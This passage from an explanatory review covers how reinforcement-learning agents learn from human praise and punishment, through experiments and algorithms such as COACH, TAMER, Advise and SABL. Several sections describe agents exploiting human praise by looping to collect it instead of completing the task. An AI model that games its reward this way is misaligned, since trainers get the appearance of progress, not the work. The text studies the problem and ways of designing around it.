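Before recruiting anyone, Ho and colleagues tested the six learners with simulated teachers. One kind of teacher rewarded the dog only for reaching the house by the path, and punished it for entering the garden or walking backwards. All six learners learned the whole task from this teacher, which showed that every algorithm could learn it given suitable scores. Another kind of teacher also rewarded each correct step along the way, and was effective mainly with the action-signalling learners.

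Human trainers taught all six learners to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners consistently went on into the house. The four reward-maximising learners stayed outside and collected praise. Ho and colleagues conclude that participants could not teach the complete task to any of these four types, though individual agents sometimes finished it, most often those that used Q-learning or started with neutral expectations. These agents were worse at maximising reward, and sometimes kept to the route they knew without discovering the loop that earned more reward.

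In this first version, the learners made a random move a fifth of the time, which could have hidden the agent's policy from trainers. The second version removed the random moves, so a dog that turned back at the door was following its policy. Trainers again succeeded much more often with the action-signalling learners. The third version replaced the dog with Alex, a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on a white carpet. Scolding and praise replaced the shocks and treats. The main result was the same, although this time the learners that could plan improved faster over the ten days than those that used Q-learning.

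Participants did not praise the steps before the goal any less when their learner was exploiting that praise. In the first version, learners that could plan received slightly more praise for those steps than Q-learning ones, even though they were better at exploiting it. In the second version, trainers of reward-maximising learners gave somewhat higher rewards for steps close to the goal. The third version showed no detectable difference between learners.

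This comparison covers only praise for correct steps. Trainers could also have broken the loops by punishing backward moves more harshly, but Ho and colleagues do not report testing this separately. If any trainers did this, it was not enough for most of them to get the agent into the house.

### Why people might teach this way

People readily score each step, which is odd if doing so fails with reward-maximising learners. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that scoring each step suits the learners people usually teach, who can ask themselves why someone praised or punished them. A father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys presumably wants her to share when he is away. If she shared only to earn praise, she would have no reason to continue without him, but she can continue if she takes his praise as information that sharing is worthwhile.

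A learner of this kind can also learn more from each score. Suppose a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair from which he could reach the kitchen counter and a knife. A child who merely avoids punishment may learn only to avoid the chair, but one who understands that the chair was a step in a plan can infer that climbing onto the counter and playing with the knife are bad too.

Ho and colleagues describe such feedback as information about the value of an action, rather than a plain verdict of right or wrong. The loop experiments cannot show which of these trainers mean. In the corridor, a trainer who reported long-run values would give 8 for going right in A and 6.2 for turning back in B, and an agent that added up these numbers would circle. Trainers may also be praising the agent relative to its past behaviour, since a standard that keeps moving can create loops too. The experiments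 are therefore stronger evidence against praise as reward than for any other meaning.

### Cartoon dogs, small grids and short sessions

Everyone in these experiments knew that the dogs and the child were not real. People might plan their incentives more carefully for an expensive robot or a pet they have to live with. But the results resemble those from Knox and Stone's experiments, where trainers worked with more abstract agents on larger grids and most of the learned feedback models contained a loop.

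The nine-tile grid also has features that encourage loops. It has a visible path with several intermediate steps to praise, and the instructions made staying on that path part of the task. A task without such an obvious route might draw less praise for intermediate steps. But a loop should be easy to notice and correct on a grid this small.

The sessions were short, with at most 100 moves in the interactive experiments. Professional animal trainers learn over much longer periods to withdraw rewards for steps an animal has mastered, and a robot's owner might learn to do the same. The simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival shows that this strategy would have worked, but Ho and colleagues' participants were beginners who had to discover it themselves.

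Knox and Stone's trainers may have discovered part of it, since most of those with the most far-sighted agents punished more than they praised. This looks like adaptation, but it could also be a selection effect. An agent that circles makes more wrong moves than one that heads for the goal, so total punishment would rise even if the trainer scored each kind of move as before. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing scores for the same few correct moves across learners, and they found no sign that people reduced their praise. The two results could both be true if trainers respond to a circling agent by punishing more but don't think of praising less.

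### Using feedback to choose actions

Designers can accept that people praise intermediate steps and instead change how the algorithm uses the praise. This is easiest when the agent also has a programmed task reward. The agent can then learn its long-run values from the task reward alone and use the trainer's scores only when it chooses an action, because adding the scores to the task reward would bring the loops back.

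Knox and Stone compared eight ways of combining the two sources in 2010 and 2012. According to Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), two of them consistently gave the best results. In action biasing, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + B × H(s,a)

where Q comes from the task reward, H records the trainer's feedback, and B sets how much influence the feedback has. In control sharing, the agent takes the trainer's favourite action with probability B, or always if B is 1 or more, and otherwise follows its own choice.

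In cell B of the corridor, the task reward gives going right a value of 10 and turning back a value of 6.2. Adding scores of +1 and −0.5, with an influence of 1, makes the totals 11 and 5.7, so the agent goes to the goal. It gains nothing by going back to earn the +1 again, because the praise never becomes part of Q. Early in training, when all the Q values are still zero, the same scores already favor going right.

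If the trainer's scores favoured turning back in B by more than 3.8, the agent would still turn back every time, however well it knew the task. The influence B therefore has to fall as the agent learns. In Griffith and colleagues' version, it goes up by 1 when the trainer scores that action in that state and down by 0.001 at every other time step. The right rates depend on how long the task takes to learn, which the designer may not know in advance.

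### Advise: counting right and wrong labels

Griffith and colleagues wanted to avoid turning feedback into a number of points at all. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each response as a label, "right" or "wrong", from a trainer who is correct with probability C. For each action in each state, it subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones to get Δ. The probability that the action is a good one is then

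C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose C is 0.8 and the trainer has judged going right in A twice, saying "right" both times. Then Δ is 2, and the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94 per cent. If the trainer later says "wrong" once, Δ falls to 1 and the probability to 80 per cent. With a less reliable trainer whose C is 0.55, two "right" labels give only 60 per cent. If C were 0.5, the labels would be noise, and the formula would always give 50 per cent.

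The agent has its own opinion too, based on the task reward. Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales them so that they add up to 1. If the agent's experience so far gives going right a 40 per cent chance of being best, and two labels from the better trainer give it 94 per cent, the combined figure is

(0.4 × 0.94) / (0.4 × 0.94 + 0.6 × 0.06) = 0.91

The more certain source has more influence, and neither source needs a separate decay rate. A long series of "right" labels makes the agent more confident about one move without leading it to return for more labels.

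Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with the alternatives on small versions of Pac-Man, where the agent collects food while avoiding a ghost, and Frogger, where it crosses a road without being run over. A simulated trainer labelled every move without errors. The scores below cover 300 games, on a scale where 0 matches an agent that learns without a trainer and 1 is the maximum.

| Method | Pac-Man | Frogger |
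|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Feedback added to the reward | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 |

When feedback was infrequent or contained errors, agents that added it to the reward could get stuck in endless loops. In Frogger, where winning earned 500 points, Griffith and colleagues had to keep each piece of feedback as small as 1 point to prevent this. In Pac-Man, the agent sometimes moved back and forth between two cells until the approaching ghost drove it away.

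The comparison favours Advise in some respects. The simulated trainer made independent errors at a fixed rate, as the formula assumes, and Advise was given that rate. Griffith and colleagues had tuned the other methods for error-free feedback and kept those settings when they made the feedback worse. Even so, action biasing did better than Advise in Pac-Man when the trainer responded to half the moves and was right 80 per cent of the time.

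The value of C for a real trainer is unknown. When Griffith and colleagues set it to 0.55 for a trainer who was right 80 per cent of the time, Advise learned little more than it would have without feedback. With C set to 1, the agent cannot discount a mistaken label. That setting still helped in these two games, but the researchers warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, particularly when feedback is rare.

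Cederborg and colleagues then tried the formula with 26 human teachers, assuming that each was right 70 per cent of the time. The teachers watched recorded Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A simulated teacher labelled the same moves using one winning strategy. On one board, agents averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with the simulated teacher and 462 with the human teachers. On a harder board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

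The human teachers probably did better because they recognised several ways to win. The simulated teacher called a move wrong whenever its own strategy called for a different one. A teacher giving correctness feedback in its strictest form, with one target action per state, would have made the same mistake. People's verdicts seem closer to "that was a good move" than to "that was the move I had in mind", which also fits the trainers who praised any step onto the path.

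### When silence is part of the verdict

Advise learns nothing from a move that the trainer ignores. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that this wastes information, because many trainers are silent for a reason. Dog trainers often give treats for correct behaviour and withhold them otherwise, so a dog that knows this habit can infer from a missing treat that it did something wrong.

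In two online studies, Loftin and colleagues classified 227 training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct moves and more than half of the incorrect ones. In 125 sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct moves but stayed silent after incorrect ones. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both. In only six, the trainer usually punished incorrect moves but stayed silent after correct ones, and in three the trainer rarely responded to either.

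This suggests another explanation for the surplus of praise among Sophie's trainers. Someone who rewards good moves and ignores bad ones gives almost only positive numbers, yet may be clearly communicating which moves are right and which are wrong. A reward-maximising algorithm records the silence as zero, so the agent can go in circles without being penalised for the wrong moves.

Loftin and colleagues' algorithm, SABL, builds the trainer's habits into a probability model. The trainer misjudges a move with probability ε. After a move that seems correct, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺, and after one that seems incorrect, with probability μ⁻. The chance of silence is then

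P(silence | correct move) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | incorrect move) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

A trainer who mostly rewards, with μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, and who misjudges one move in ten, stays silent after 18 per cent of correct moves and 82 per cent of incorrect ones. An agent that thought a move had a 50 per cent chance of being correct should lower its estimate to 18 per cent when this trainer stays silent. If the trainer usually responds to both kinds of move, so that μ⁺ and μ⁻ are both 0.1, silence is equally likely after either kind and the agent learns nothing from it.

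A second version, I-SABL, estimates the trainer's habits during training. In user studies, Loftin and colleagues found that the two algorithms needed less feedback than algorithms that treat feedback as a number to maximise. Their basic model treats each move as a separate episode, so this advantage comes from interpreting the feedback better, not from avoiding loops.

An agent can learn badly if it misreads its teacher's silence. Cederborg and colleagues' teachers were silent about 30 per cent of the time, and agents learned best when they took silence as approval, whereas a dog waiting for a treat takes it as disapproval. This held even when the experimenters had told teachers that the Pac-Man agent would take silence to mean it could have done better. Part of the reason may be that the recordings showed mostly sensible play. Labelling every recorded move "good", without consulting any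 teacher, also worked better than labelling every one "bad".

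## Feedback that changes as the learner improves

The models behind TAMER, Advise and SABL assume that a trainer who praises a move today would judge it the same way after a hundred correct repetitions. This is true of a task reward by definition, but MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that it is not true of human scores. Earlier experimenters had often seen trainers give less feedback as training went on, but fatigue could explain this. To rule it out, MacGlashan and colleagues had people score the same step at the same stage of training and varied only what the agent had done before.

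### One step, three histories

The participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The grid had two rows and five columns, with two green tiles in the bottom row between the dog and its goal, according to *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020), a thesis by one of the experimenters. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles, while a "good" dog took the shortest route around them. An "alright" dog also avoided them but first stepped left, away from the goal, which made its route longer.

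MacGlashan and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups and told them how well their dog already behaved. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved badly for one group, alright for another and well for the third. In the third episode, every dog behaved alright, whatever feedback it had received. The experimenters then compared the groups' scores, on the slider from −50 to 50, for the first step of that episode, the step to the left.

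| Group | Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

On Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, scores were significantly above zero in the improving group (Z = 1.71, p < 0.05) and significantly below zero in the steady group (Z = −3.15, p < 0.01) and the degrading group (Z = −2.33, p < 0.05). Scores also differed between groups (Kruskal-Wallis test, p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, the improving group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01), but the steady and degrading groups did not differ reliably from each other.

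No function of state and action alone can produce this pattern, because the state and the action were the same for everyone. Feedback based strictly on correctness doesn't fit either, because a step to the left is never on the shortest route, so every group should have marked it wrong. Fatigue is also a poor explanation, because the slider returned to "Do Nothing" before every score, and a tired trainer's scores would have drifted towards zero, not below it.

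The result still depends on one step in one small grid. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part, though a Z of −3.15 requires at least about a dozen in the steady group. Not everyone rewarded improvement, either. About half the improving group gave 24 or more, so the other half must have averaged below zero for the mean to be 9.8.

The experiment also can't show what people were comparing the step with. They may have formed a picture of the dog's policy, as the researchers suppose, or only remembered the last episode, or reacted to being told that the dog was "bad". They may even have been predicting what the dog would do next. When a dog that always walks through the green tiles turns left, it seems to be about to go round them, and a trainer could praise the step for that reason. All of these would make feedback depend on the agent's past behaviour, but only some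 would make the feedback an advantage.

### Praise that fades, grows or turns into blame

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage, which shifts as the agent's behaviour changes, reproduces three habits that animal trainers learn to use deliberately.

The best-known form of changing feedback is to praise a correct action less as the learner adopts it. In the two-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, going right in A has an advantage of about +1.3 for an agent that moves at random. The advantage falls to about +0.2 once the agent goes right nine times out of ten in both cells, and to 0 once it always does. Meanwhile, the advantage of going left in A changes from −1.3 to −1.8, because a mistake is now further below the agent's usual performance. Wang gives the example of a puppy that earns a big treat for learning to sit, while a well-trained adult dog may get nothing for sitting.

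Trainers also scale their feedback to the size of the improvement. For the random agent, going right earns +4.2 in B but only +1.3 in A, because turning back loses more when the agent is next to the goal. The learner can use these differences to identify which decisions matter most, which it could not do if trainers only marked actions as correct or incorrect, or praised every good step equally.

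The remaining habit is to praise a half-right action and later withdraw the praise. To see it in the corridor, give the agent a third option in A, a detour that costs 2 instead of 1 and also leads to B. If the agent always goes right in B, the detour is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. Its advantage depends on what the agent usually does in A:

- If the agent always bumps against the wall, V(A) is −10 and the detour has an advantage of +17.
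- If the agent always takes the detour, V(A) is 7 and the advantage is 0.
- If the agent always goes right, V(A) is 8 and the advantage is −1.

MacGlashan and colleagues call this strategy "policy shaping", a name Griffith and colleagues also use for an unrelated method. The strategy gives the learner a direction to follow even when it is far from the best behaviour and might take a long time to find it by chance.

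These three cases correspond to the improving, steady and degrading groups. If feedback matched advantage, their mean scores would be positive, zero and negative respectively, but the steady group's mean was −18.3, clearly below zero and, if anything, lower than the degrading group's. Ho and colleagues found a deviation in the other direction, as trainers kept praising correct steps after their dog had become perfect. People therefore seem to combine credit for improvement with a fixed idea of what is right. Wang suggests that a trainer who sees no progress may grow disappointed and start to punish behaviour that used to be acceptable, and acknowledges that the advantage function cannot represent human feedback perfectly.

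In the corridor, scores measured against the best possible behaviour created no positive loops, and the same holds for any fixed policy. When an action has only one possible outcome s′, its advantage is

A(s,a) = R(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the task reward plus a potential-based term, with V as the potential. A trainer who kept scoring against one fixed idea of the agent's policy would therefore leave the best policy unchanged, even for a learner that adds up the scores. For the random agent, the −4.2 for going from B back to A outweighs the +1.3 for going from A to B. But this guarantee no longer holds when the agent's policy, and therefore V, changes between scores. This is one reason Q-learning had mixed results with advantage feedback in simulation.

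### Why the later scores cancel

COACH avoids this difficulty because it does not collect the scores. Shah and colleagues prove a result for reward feedback, and their Theorem 4 is the counterpart for advantage feedback. Theorem 4 is surprising because an advantage already includes future reward, so the trace would seem to count that reward twice.

It does not, because the later advantages average to zero. Suppose the random agent goes right from A and arrives in B. Half the time it then goes right and scores +4.2, and half the time it turns back and scores −4.2. The trace passes this second score back to the move in A, but on average it passes back nothing. The same holds for any policy, because V is by definition the average of the Q values:

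E[A(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ] = 0

Every later score drops out in the same way, which leaves each action with its own advantage. The expected change over an episode is

Σₜ γᵗ E[gₜ A(sₜ,aₜ)]

where gₜ is again the change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely. The last step is to replace A with Q. The difference between them, V(sₜ), is the same for every action in the state, so it contributes

V(sₜ) Σₐ ∇π(sₜ,a) = V(sₜ) ∇1 = 0

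The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same amount, and a bonus given equally to every action has no effect on average. This leaves Σₜ γᵗ E[gₜ Q(sₜ,aₜ)], the same policy gradient that E-COACH follows under reward feedback, so the same limits apply.

The proof also shows how much error the method tolerates. Suppose a trainer is too strict in A and gives the random agent +0.3 for going right and −2.3 for going left, instead of +1.3 and −1.3. With no trace, the average update is unchanged, because only the difference between the two scores matters, so a trainer can misjudge the agent's general level without misleading it. A trace leaves less room for error. If the trainer's scores in B are always too generous, the excess also reinforces whatever move led there, just as a reward for reaching B would.

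Simple reward and punishment keys cause a related problem. Wang warns that learning can become unstable when trainers give only the sign of the advantage, +1 or −1, and the algorithm uses a trace. In the corridor, for example, when the agent goes right nine times out of ten, the advantages in A are about +0.19 and −1.74, which average to zero, but their signs average +0.8. The trace gives each earlier action a share of this surplus, whether or not it was correct. Wang's solution is to give the trainer separate channels, one with a short trace for frequent comments on single actions and another with a long trace for judging longer stretches of behaviour.

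### Judging a policy from the outside

The trainer can only estimate the agent's policy by watching it, and what the agent does may give a misleading picture.

In Deep COACH, the version for neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, the trainer can't see how strongly the agent prefers an action. The agent always takes its most probable action, because trainers find it hard to judge an agent whose actions vary at random. The designers also keep the probabilities close to equal so that a few scores can change the agent's choice. An agent that assigns 51 per cent to going right therefore looks the same to the trainer as one that assigns 99 per cent. But going right in A has an advantage of about 1.3 under the first policy and 0.02 under the second. A trainer who sees the agent go right every time would reasonably conclude that it has learned the move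 and stop praising it, even though a few stray scores could still change the agent's choice.

People can also misjudge whether an agent has improved. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had participants correct an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava in a grid. After each of five rounds, the agent switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. Participants in three of the four groups then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The analysis covered 280 people, all of whom knew that an update could make the agent worse.

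In one study, people compared an agent's policies before and after an update. When the update had made the agent worse on average over 18 boards, people who watched both policies on the board they had just corrected chose the better one only 42.0 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for people who watched a board chosen to bring out the difference. The first group may still have been responding to what they saw, since a policy can improve on one board and get worse on most others. But a trainer normally sees only the situations the agent happens to be in. The study suggests that trainers may keep giving credit for progress after an agent has started to get worse elsewhere, though it does not directly measure errors in advantage feedback because participants compared whole policies rather than scoring steps.

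### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a real robot that had a camera and could drive forwards or backwards, turn either way or stay still. One of the researchers, who understood the algorithm, trained the robot using a game controller whose buttons gave feedback of +1, −1 or +4. The trainer could not see the image features the robot used to make decisions.

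Three of the five behaviours involved only a pink ball. The robot learned to follow it, to approach it when it was far away and back off when it was near, and to "hide" by backing away from a nearby ball and turning away from a distant one. The trainer built the other two behaviours from parts. To make the robot go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach each object and then turn away, training with one object at a time. When both objects were present, the robot alternated between them without further training.

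The trainer taught the last behaviour, driving to the cylinder, with a technique from animal training called luring. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder. A single +4, with its very long trace, reinforced the whole approach, and afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

With COACH, each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including checking that it worked. The trainer praised new behaviour strongly, gradually praised it less, and then gave further feedback only on the parts that needed correction. With TAMER, the robot learned the three ball behaviours but neither of the two composite ones. TAMER spreads each score over the actions of the last fraction of a second, so one reward at the cylinder could not reinforce the whole approach. The robot also tended to forget earlier lessons while learning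 new ones, and it drifted off course when it had to return to the ball.

MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to TAMER's use of each score as a target for its prediction, and demonstrated this with a robot. They taught it to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large total, and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it one ordinary reward for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was so far below the predicted score that it lowered the prediction for staying still below the one for driving forward.

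This matters beyond the staged case because the experiment with the dog and common practice in animal training both suggest that trainers will gradually praise less. In the TAMER loop described earlier, silence doesn't change the agent's prediction, so a trainer who stops praising abruptly does no harm. But a trainer who tapers off gradually keeps lowering the score the agent expects for the right action, until another action has a higher score. Fading praise doesn't cause this problem under COACH.

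The robot study shows that COACH can work on a fast, noisy machine, but it is weak evidence about how people teach. The trainer co-wrote the paper and deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the results as qualitative and give no success rates over repeated trials. The comparison with TAMER also cannot separate the effects of two differences, since COACH interpreted the scores differently and had a much longer memory for past actions.

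### Later evidence

Deep COACH extended the method to raw images in the video game Minecraft. In 10 to 15 minutes, and with fewer than a hundred scores, the agent learned to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room and to patrol the room's edge clockwise. The original COACH failed to learn either task reliably from similar input. It sometimes kept choosing one action regardless of feedback, which is a risk for any trainer who does not gradually reduce praise. A neural-network version of TAMER learned to reach the block but needed many more scores before its behaviour began to change. On patrol it stopped frequently, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered.

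The Deep COACH researchers also counted the scores and found that they became rarer as the agent improved, which they take as a sign of policy dependence. But a trainer who simply punished every wrong move would also give less feedback as mistakes became rarer, and feedback to the TAMER agent declined as well. Testing policy dependence would require comparing scores for the same action at different levels of the agent's skill. The trainers were two of the paper's authors, and the paper leaves tests with ordinary users to future work.

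*Pref-GUIDE* comes closer to such a comparison. It uses live scores from 50 people, who each guided agents in three visual games, including a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. The researchers compared nearly identical stretches of play at least 100 time steps apart and found that the same person often scored them very differently. They suggest that people reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal. Their method therefore compares scores only within five-second windows, assuming that a person's standard hardly changes in that time. Removing the windows made the resulting agents worse.

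A changing standard would explain these results, but so would lapses of attention or inconsistency. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues found that people who scored a robot on a scale labelled the same data less consistently than people who could only choose between good and bad. *Pref-GUIDE* did not test whether scores for the same behaviour fell as the agent became more skilled, as they would if the scores reflected advantage. Unlike the dog experiment, it did not assign participants to agents of different skill, so skill, time and tiredness all changed together.

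No replication of the three-group experiment appears to have been published, but reviews treat its conclusion as established. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) classifies algorithms by whether they assume that feedback depends on the agent's policy, and Metz and colleagues list this dependence among the general properties of human feedback. In August 2026, Bahrpeyma still cited the 2017 study as showing that people reward improvement relative to the learner's current competence. That conclusion is plausible and fits the way trainers taper their praise, but the only controlled evidence that feedback changes sign is still the score for one step to the left.

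## Late, missing and uneven feedback

Shah and colleagues' proofs assume that the trainer scores every step, on time and on a consistent scale. Even a trainer whose standards never changed could not do this, because people react late, often give no feedback, and use the same numbers differently from one minute to the next.

### Praise that arrives half a second late

People usually respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. This delay hardly matters in Tetris, where the agent places less than one piece per second and the trainer can respond before the next one. But a robot that chooses an action every 100 milliseconds will choose about two to eight more actions before the feedback arrives, which makes the delay a serious problem.

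Suppose such a robot is turning on the spot to find a ball, and comes to face it during the step that begins at time 0. The trainer presses the praise key at 0.5 seconds. By then the robot has taken four more steps and is turning away from the ball. If the algorithm gives the score to the latest step, it rewards the robot for turning away.

TAMER spreads each score over recent steps instead. Knox and Stone describe the trainer's delay by a probability density f, and give each step a credit c equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it:

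c = ∫ f(x) dx, from the time since the step ended to the time since it began

If every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely, each of the six 100-millisecond steps in that range gets 1/6 of the credit. The robot's two latest steps get none, since nobody could have reacted to them yet. Five-sixths of the credit therefore goes to steps other than the one that deserved the praise. Repetition can correct this, because the right action falls inside the window every time while the actions around it vary. But if the robot always makes the same movements before and after facing the ball, the learner cannot tell from the scores whether the praise was for facing the ball or for those movements.

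Designers also have to decide how to use the credit. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes two methods. The first compares the score with a weighted average of the predictions for all the credited steps, so a score of +1 fits a prediction of 1 for each of the six. The second multiplies the score by each step's credit and uses the result, here 1/6, as that step's label. A one-step learner can use either method because it only compares actions within a state. But the two methods produce predictions that differ by a factor of six from the same key press, so the learned values are not absolute measures of the task reward.

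There is no agreed probability distribution for the feedback delay. Knox and Stone used 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for Mountain Car, where the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) modeled the delay in spoken feedback with a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and then tails off. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which adapts TAMER to neural networks, allowed delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds. Despite this wide window, 15 minutes of feedback was enough to train agents that often beat their trainers at the Atari game Bowling. The agents learned only from the human feedback, without using the game's points.

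### Traces and late scores

An eligibility trace also passes a score back to earlier actions, but it gives the latest action the most weight, which is wrong if the trainer reacts late. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore made COACH add each action to the trace only after a fixed delay. On their TurtleBot, the delay was six steps, or 0.198 seconds, and the trace decay λ was 0.95. With these settings, an action taken half a second before the score got about 63 per cent of the weight of the latest eligible action, and an action taken two seconds before got about 6 per cent.

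The trace now both allows for slow reactions and credits actions for their later consequences. A designer who shortens it to pin down which action the trainer meant also makes the learner more short-sighted. TAMER's density only allows for slow reactions, because TAMER relies on the trainer to consider an action's consequences when giving feedback.

A trace that never fades, like the one in E-COACH, works well even when scores arrive late. A late score also reinforces actions taken after the event being scored, even though they could not have caused it. For a fixed policy this misplaced credit averages to zero, for the same reason that an equal bonus for every action in a state has no effect. The delay therefore adds noise to the updates but does not bias them, as long as the trainer's timing does not depend on those later actions. The exception is the end of an episode. If the agent in the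 two-cell corridor reaches the goal and the program immediately resets the trace, the +10 arrives too late to reinforce the moves that earned it, so the program has to wait for the trainer's score before starting the next episode.

Algorithms that ignore the delay can lose the benefit of feedback altogether. In *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018), a simulated trainer gave +1 when an agent in a maze moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. The agent also received a programmed reward of −0.01 per step and +1 at the goal. Adding immediate feedback to the programmed reward improved a deep Q-learning agent, but when the feedback arrived 0.8 steps late on average, the agent did no better than one without a trainer.

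DQN-TAMER did best. Like action biasing, it uses the feedback only to choose actions. It also corrected for delay, using delay probabilities that were deliberately wrong, so a rough correction seems to be enough. Because the algorithm also kept the feedback out of its long-run values, these results do not show how much the correction alone contributed.

### Three readings of silence

A trainer cannot score a robot 30 times a second, so most steps get no response. The algorithm could treat silence as a reward of zero, ignore it, or take it as mild approval. Suppose a one-step learner predicts a score of 0.8 for a good move and −0.5 for a bad one. The trainer then stays silent through ten repetitions of each. With a learning rate of 0.2, the predictions become:

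| Reading of silence | Good move | Bad move |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| No information | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| Mild approval, scored as +0.1 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

If the agent treats silence as a score of zero, it gradually forgets what the trainer taught it. If it treats silence as approval, it also learns to expect a positive score for a bad move. Knox and Stone avoid both problems by skipping the update when there is no feedback, since the trainer may be distracted or may have stopped because the agent is already good enough. However, the agent then learns nothing from a silence the trainer intended as a message.

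Treating silence as zero reward is safe for a long-horizon learner only if the silences are random. A trainer who misses half of all steps at random halves the average reward everywhere, which slows learning but leaves the best policy unchanged. But people are more likely to fall silent when they are bored. In the twenty-cell corridor, with a reward of −1 per step, +10 at the goal and γ = 0.9, a trainer might stop scoring the agent's repeated bumps against the far wall but still score every other move accurately. Staying at the wall is then worth 0 and heading for the goal is worth −7.3, so the agent stays at the wall.

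Treating silence as mild approval is riskier still, because it adds a constant positive reward to every unscored step. Suppose a trainer gives +1 at the goal and is otherwise silent. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 0.1 for each silent step can get a discounted return of 10 by never reaching the goal.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing*, object to coding silence as zero. Zero is better than −1, which might mean the agent should keep its action, but worse than +1, which might mean it should try another. They instead infer what silence means from each trainer's habits, as SABL does. These habits differ between groups of trainers. Staying silent after wrong moves was common in two studies that recruited partly from dog-training communities. In a third study, on Mechanical Turk, trainers usually responded to both right and wrong moves in 446 of 519 sessions, so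 their silence carried much less information. That study also offered a bonus for a well-trained agent, which may have encouraged trainers to respond more.

Telling people how the agent will interpret silence does not necessarily help. Cederborg and colleagues told 13 of their Pac-Man teachers that the agent would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. These teachers' agents averaged 447 points on one board and 371 on the other, compared with 462 and 413 when teachers had no instructions about silence. The other 13 teachers were told that silence would mean the agent could have done better, and their agents averaged 459 and 410, almost as high as without instructions.

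These agents also learned from the game's own reward, so they would eventually have found the best policy whatever their teachers did. Misreading a teacher's silence could only slow them down. An agent that learns only from human feedback has no other reward to correct the mistake.

### The same clip, scored twice

It is hard to test whether people score consistently during live training, because the agent's behaviour changes along with the scores. Yu and colleagues therefore used recordings, asking 90 Mechanical Turk workers to judge 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and half scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers did not tell the workers that the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred in the same order, and three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand did not notice.

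Workers who rated clips as good or bad gave the same answer both times for 76.3 per cent of clips. Those who used the 0-to-10 scale repeated their exact score for only 25.2 per cent, but their two scores were within one point for 58.2 per cent and within two points for 77.7 per cent. Yu and colleagues conclude that the two groups were about equally consistent if one allows for small differences. This seems fair, since two random scores from 0 to 10 would be within two points about 40 per cent of the time, and two random good-or-bad answers would match half the time.

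Such differences would be fairly harmless if they were random, because they would average out. But for 74 of the 90 workers, including 41 of the 45 who used the 0-to-10 scale, the average score shifted between the two halves by more than about a twentieth of the scale. More workers became generous over time than became stricter. The robot had not improved, so the learner's progress cannot explain the shift.

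Such a shift matters to a one-step learner mainly when the learner compares a move scored early with one scored late, but it changes the value of finishing for a long-horizon learner. If a designer rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, a shift of half a point becomes 0.1 per step, the same constant that kept the agent wandering when it treated silence as approval.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, had already argued that models of human feedback should differ between people and change over time. The button experiment also supports using different models for different people. After correction for multiple comparisons, the average worker using the 0-to-10 scale gave significantly different scores from 84 per cent of the others in the same group. For binary answers, the figure was 58 per cent.

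### STEADY: sorting scores into good and bad

Yu and colleagues' algorithm STEADY (2023) works out what each person's numbers mean from the numbers themselves. It assumes that every trainer has one range of scores for behaviour they like and another for behaviour they dislike. It runs as follows:

1. Put each of the first 20 scores in a favourable group if it is above their average, and in an unfavourable group otherwise.
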